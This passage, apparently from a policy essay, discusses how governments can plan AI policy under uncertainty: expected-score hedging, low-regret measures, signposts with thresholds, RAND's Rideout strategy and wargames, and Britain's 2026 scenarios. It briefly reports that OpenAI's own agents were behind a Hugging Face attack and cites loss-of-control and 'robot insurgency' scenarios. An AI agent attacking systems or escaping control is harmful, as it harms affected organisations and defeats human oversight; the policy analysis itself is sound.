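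The case for hedging also depends on the first pound spent on each measure doing more good than the last. If half the money bought exactly half the benefit, splitting would score 55, 50 and 45, the averages of the other two policies' scores. It would still have the best worst case and the lowest regret, but it could never have the highest expected score. If both programmes needed a minimum budget to work at all, splitting would do even worse.

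A government should therefore vary its scores as well as its probabilities, and focus most of its research on the numbers that could change its choice. In this example, studying how well inspection works with wide access would be more useful than refining the scores for matched rivals, where the policies differ by at most 5 points.

### Measures that help in most futures

Officials can sort real measures by the futures in which they help, even without exact scores. In August 2026, Fist, Khan and colleagues proposed such measures for the United States in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written for the Institute for Progress. They want the government to prepare for AI that automates AI research, without assuming that this will happen.

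They set five tests for a policy measure. It should target only work that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and it should not slow the spread of existing AI. It should cost little or bring clear benefits even if automated research and its dangers prove unlikely. It should not put cautious laboratories or countries at a disadvantage, or create a regulator that someone could easily misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies.

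Testing capacity meets these criteria well, because experts at CAISI, the American testing centre, could examine a closed model before release or a Chinese open model afterwards. Fist and colleagues want CAISI to have at least $84 million a year, and they also support compulsory incident reports. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and it covers models that a company uses only internally. But developers can't report incidents they haven't noticed, and OpenAI took days to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents.

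For cyber defence, they propose "Operation Patchlight", a three-year national effort to find and fix flaws in open-source software with frontier AI. Another project would translate old code into Rust, a programming language that prevents whole classes of security flaws. For biology, they want to spend $80 million a year on detecting new pathogens in waste water, travellers and patients, as well as stockpiling respirators. They argue that attackers mainly lack information and know-how, which AI can supply, while defenders mainly lack factories and equipment, which take longer to build.

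*Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (RAND, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the disagreement among experts. It proposes resilience, the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover, as the central goal of AI policy. It criticises governments for doing nothing about social media and for waiting to see what AI does. The goal of resilience doesn't determine how much to spend on hospitals, power grids or disease monitoring, so a government still has to compare specific measures.

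Other measures suit only some futures. In RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025), Jim Mitre gives two examples. An American crash programme to build AGI makes sense if the main aim is to stay ahead, but it could push China into a race and make the world less stable. A moratorium deals with the danger of an AI escaping control, but another country could use the pause to take the lead. Mitre doesn't claim to know which future is most plausible, and he advises against designing a strategy around any single problem.

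### Hidden dependence on one future

A measure that looks useful in every future may still depend on a particular kind of AI industry. Officials can check by asking, for each future, who would have to do what for the measure to work.

| Measure | What it relies on | Where it is weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Securing model weights | The most dangerous models stay closed | Wide access |
| Testing models | Testers can examine the best models in time | A secretive national project |
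| Reporting incidents | Operators are known and notice their own failures | Wide access |
| Cyber defence | Defenders can keep using good AI | Few developers who restrict access |
| Screening DNA orders | Buyers have to go through suppliers who screen | Any future with easy ways round them |
| Backups and respirators | Institutions buy and maintain them | No particular future |

Securing model weights against theft is valuable if a few companies own the dangerous models, but it protects nobody from a model whose developer has published the weights. It holds up across several futures only because developers will probably keep some of their best models closed for several years. In countries that import AI, cyber defence is less reliable if a few companies control the models. A hospital that uses an American model to find its security flaws loses that protection if the developer withdraws access,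 so it also needs an open model it can run itself. Backups and respirators hold up best because they work regardless of who built the AI behind an attack.

Incident reporting works less well when access is wide, because thousands of operators may be unknown to the authorities. But it has an additional use when rivals are evenly matched. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* presents a model in which two states first decide how closely to supervise their own AI industries. Each state then chooses repeatedly, until AGI arrives, whether to keep an agreement on restraint, race openly or cheat in secret. A state that can't see what its own companies are doing can't prove that it is keeping its promises. Registers of compute, audits of data centres and incident reports can supply this proof.

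Fear of a shared catastrophe deters some cheating in the model, but not cheating whose only aim is to reach AGI first. Stopping that requires detection, which works less well as AGI seems closer because less time remains to punish a cheat. The findings suggest building oversight early, even before any agreement exists. Whether restraint is feasible depends on the state that finds transparency more burdensome, so one country might even gain by helping its rival set up a register.

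### Measures that change the odds

Export controls, mergers of developers and public funding for open models affect which future arrives, so in the worked example they change p. If a government raised p from 0.45 to 0.60 and then chose licensing, its expected score would rise from 57.25 to 60. If it instead lowered p to 0.30 and chose defences, its score would rise to 59. The score rises in both cases because a more predictable future lets the government specialise.

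These figures are a fair guide only if the scores measure how good the whole outcome is. If they measure only how well the safety policy works, they leave out most of what people disagree about, such as prices and the danger of dictatorship. A government could then easily steer towards the future that is simplest to regulate and call it the best.

Several recommendations by Fist and colleagues have this effect. They estimate that American companies can use about ten times as much AI compute as Chinese ones and are about eight months ahead. They think tighter controls on chips and chip-making machines could increase the compute advantage to well over a hundredfold. They also cite an industry estimate that stopping Chinese companies from training on American models' answers would add seven months to the lead. They think these and other measures could extend the lead to more than two years.

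The extra time would be useful for building defences and would give the United States more influence in negotiations. But such controls are hard to call low-regret. China might respond by speeding up or by building its own chip industry. Someone who fears concentrated power might regret the controls most if they worked, because a two-year lead would amount to centralised development if the American companies acted together. The proposals for testing, repairs and disease monitoring don't require anyone to prefer one of these futures.

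### Assumption-based planning

Once a government has chosen a plan, it can use assumption-based planning to decide which signposts to watch. Planners concentrate on the assumptions that are essential to the plan and could plausibly fail during its lifetime.

Suppose a middle-sized country splits its budget between supervising developers and protecting public services. Its plan assumes that people will keep using computers in hospitals, which is essential but hardly in doubt. It also assumes that defenders will have some warning before attackers get new cyber tools, that customers will have several AI suppliers, and that foreign developers will keep selling their best models there. All three could fail within a few years. The country might choose these signposts:

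| Assumption | Signpost and threshold | Owner | Prepared response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders get enough warning | Open models are less than four months behind on cyber tasks in two quarterly tests in a row | Testing institute | The health ministry pays repair teams, already under contract, to secure hospitals within three months |
| Customers have several suppliers | The effective number of AI suppliers, by revenue, stays below three for a year | Competition authority | The authority opens an inquiry it has already planned and can require companies to let customers move their data |
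| Foreign developers keep selling | A leading model is on sale abroad for six months but not in the country | Technology ministry | The ministry activates a standby contract to run the best open model in domestic data centres |

The thresholds are illustrative, but the main measurements available by late 2026 would not have crossed any of them. AISI's estimate for cyber was 4 to 7 months, although the lower end is right at the threshold. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* estimated that the market for model services in early 2026 was as concentrated as one with 4.8 equal suppliers.

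The four-month threshold comes from working backwards. Suppose hospitals are in serious danger once the lag falls to two months, and the lag is shrinking by one month each quarter. Confirming the first test result takes a quarter and securing the hospitals takes another, so the first alarm has to come at four months. If the repairs took two years, the alarm would have to come at eleven months. The country would already be too late, so work that takes that long has to begin without waiting for a signpost.

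A country may also need a threshold for open models falling further behind. They are about 18 months behind in the British Transformation Economy scenario, so a general lag of 12 months could be an early sign of that future. The prepared response would be to reduce dependence on a few foreign suppliers, since attackers would be getting new tools more slowly.

Fist and colleagues propose something similar for automated AI research. They want CAISI to write "if-then" commitments, in which reaching a specified level of capability or risk triggers a safeguard or a decision about release. However, under their proposal for slowing frontier development, crossing a risk threshold would only require the company and the government to consider moving staff and compute to safer work. If there is no deadline for deciding, they could keep considering it while the research continues.

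### False alarms and late ones

Suppose each quarterly test has a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm. Over four years, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 81 per cent. If the country acts only after two alarms in a row, the chance that it acts on false alarms falls to about 13 per cent, assuming the errors are independent. Waiting for the second alarm delays the response by three months when the danger is real, which is a large part of the warning time if open models are only four to seven months behind.

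The ministry should require stronger evidence for more expensive or disruptive responses. If securing the hospitals costs £20 million and would prevent £100 million of damage if the threat is real, the ministry should act once the chance of a real threat is above 20 per cent. It should then expect many alarms to be false. A ban on publishing model weights would affect many more people, so the same weak evidence could justify checking the test results and drafting rules, but not imposing the ban.

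Repeated false alarms may also lead officials to ignore later warnings. A staged response reduces this problem. After one bad test, the institute could repeat it with different tasks, while the ministry could call in the repair teams but release the rest of the money only after a second test. Officials also need to watch for manipulation, since a developer could influence a signpost by timing its releases or tuning a model to a public test. Private tests by a body that doesn't gain from the result make manipulation harder.

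### RAND's AGI Rideout strategy

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that an all-out race to AGI is dangerous for the United States. They propose a national strategy that would make the American AI industry and its supporting systems more resilient, develop ways to counter an opponent's new AI-enabled weapons, and avoid disaster whatever course the technology takes. The strategy does not aim to win the race or to slow AI progress.

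In RAND's podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller compare AI development to shooting rapids in a boat. The crew can steer a little but can't control the river, and a route that looked safe may lead to a boulder. They think governments have only limited influence over the speed and direction of AI, and that the transition may last longer than many people expect because AI will improve unevenly across fields.

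The name comes from nuclear strategy. In the 1950s, American leaders feared that a surprise attack could destroy their weapons before they could respond, so they had reason to act quickly in a crisis. By the late 1960s, both superpowers had arsenals that could survive a first strike, so leaders could wait, check what had happened and recover from a misunderstanding. Frelinger and Mueller want AI policy to give decision-makers time in the same way.

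The comparison is limited, however, because it is unclear what in AI would play the role of nuclear weapons that survive an attack. Even a few such weapons could destroy cities, so the prospect of their survival could deter an attacker. In AI, a rival with much better models might get around older defences. The strategy of surviving the transition therefore assumes that a country can fall behind for a while and still protect itself. It could fail if the first country to build AGI quickly gained an overwhelming and permanent advantage. Leads are short for now, which supports the assumption, but automated AI research could change that.

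Resilience has some value even for a country that wants to win the AI competition. Another paper from RAND describes that competition as five simultaneous races and argues that managing AI risks well could help a company or country in all of them. This is most plausible if serious incidents become common, because a company that can contain one may keep its customers while competitors shut down their systems.

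In RAND's *Maintaining Freedom of Action* (2026), Matt Chessen compares seven basic strategies for superintelligence, including acceleration, deterrence and a moratorium, each of which depends on unsettled assumptions. He argues that committing too early or too late removes options, and recommends that the United States build and protect its advantage while keeping its ability to choose. This advice is sound as long as waiting does little harm. It is less useful when a government needs years to build something, or when a rival mistakes preparations meant to preserve choice for an attempt to win the race.

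### The Day After AGI exercises

Since 2025, RAND has used games to study how people might make decisions in such a crisis. Its Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulations for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners. In a typical exercise, participants play advisers to the American president, and someone playing the national security adviser leads the discussion.

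*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of one exercise. Participants first learned from intelligence reports that China had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claimed to have reached what it considered AGI and asked the government for direct support.

The participants had to judge whether these claims were true before they could decide what to do, and their advice depended on how much time they thought was left. Their estimates of that time depended on what they meant by AGI. Those who expected the first country to build it to gain a decisive advantage favoured a more aggressive response, one that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures. Those more worried about falling behind China wanted to speed up American progress or counter China's, while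 those more worried about safety were willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with China.

Participants also thought the government needed to understand frontier AI at home and abroad, and to have a way of working with private developers. Predd and colleagues report that participants wanted to be able to assess quickly whether an AGI breakthrough would give its owner a lasting advantage. In the terms of the worked example, this information would have been very valuable because it could have changed their choice, which is a strong argument for building testing capacity before a company claims such a breakthrough.

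*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports similar priorities from another exercise. Participants wanted rapid analysis of AI and cyber incidents, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed response plan, all in place before the crisis. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* draws on 26 further games, played between June 2025 and February 2026, on subjects from a cyber surprise to energy in Europe and on the Korean peninsula. Participants in those games also listed the preparations and response plans they thought necessary.

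These games show what people notice under pressure and which beliefs lead them to different advice. They are weak evidence about which policies work, because the participants never saw the real-world effects of their decisions. The repeated call for preparation is also partly a result of the format, since a game that begins with a sudden crisis makes preparation look valuable. A game about years of wasted spending would do the same for restraint. An institution could balance this by running the same exercise with a company claim of AGI that turns out to be wrong.

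### The British scenarios in use

The Government Office for Science wants departments to use its 2026 scenarios as a shared baseline, which would at least mean they test their plans against the same futures. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) lists the office's recommendations, which include asking how departments would meet their objectives in each future, where their plans would fail, and what they would need to measure to know which future was approaching.

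The office describes three kinds of exercise. In a stress test, officials try out a policy in all five scenarios and look for changes that would help in several. In backcasting, they choose a future they want and work backwards to the steps needed now. They can also test a plan against a shock, such as the end of a trend they had expected to continue. In one of the office's examples, which concerns centralisation, officials expect that if one big technology company gets ahead, the others will catch up quickly, and they consider what would happen if the others didn't.

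According to the Government Office for Science, departments across government have used the earlier scenarios. Its one detailed case study describes how the Department of Health and Social Care adapted three of the 2026 scenarios. The department examined how each would affect patients, staff, fairness, and the health and care systems. It then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI industry, analysed the transcripts for common themes, and revised its scenarios.

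This is careful work, and using the same questions for each scenario made the futures easier to compare. But the case study describes only the method and doesn't name any programme the department started, stopped or changed. It is evidence that officials can adapt the scenarios, but not that adapting them improved a decision.

### How the work fails before it reaches a budget

Scenario work can fail simply because it comes at the wrong point in the budget cycle. If a ministry fixes its spending in March and holds a workshop in June, ideas from the workshop may have to wait nine months for money. Fist and colleagues estimated in August 2026 that Chinese organisations would be able to deploy models with the abilities of Claude Mythos by the end of the year. On that estimate, a ministry that found a weakness in its hospitals in June 2026 would still be waiting for its next budget when those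 organisations could deploy such models.

The people who take part in a scenario exercise may also lack the power to act on it. A foresight team can recommend hospital repairs, but the finance director has to pay for them and hospital managers have to take machines out of service. If neither takes part, the team may produce a convincing scenario and a recommendation that nobody has agreed to carry out. Thirteen government departments and bodies, including the Treasury, contributed to workshops for the British scenarios. The Treasury is therefore more likely to understand a later request for money, though it has not committed to paying.

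A ministry with £100 million for AI resilience, for example, could start by spending £75 million on measures that help in most futures and holding £25 million in reserve for the prepared responses, with written rules on who may release the money and when. This would delay £25 million of useful repairs, so the reserve is worth keeping only if the signposts are reliable enough to improve how the ministry spends it. If no signpost has been crossed by an agreed date, the ministry should spend the reserve on the next most useful repairs.
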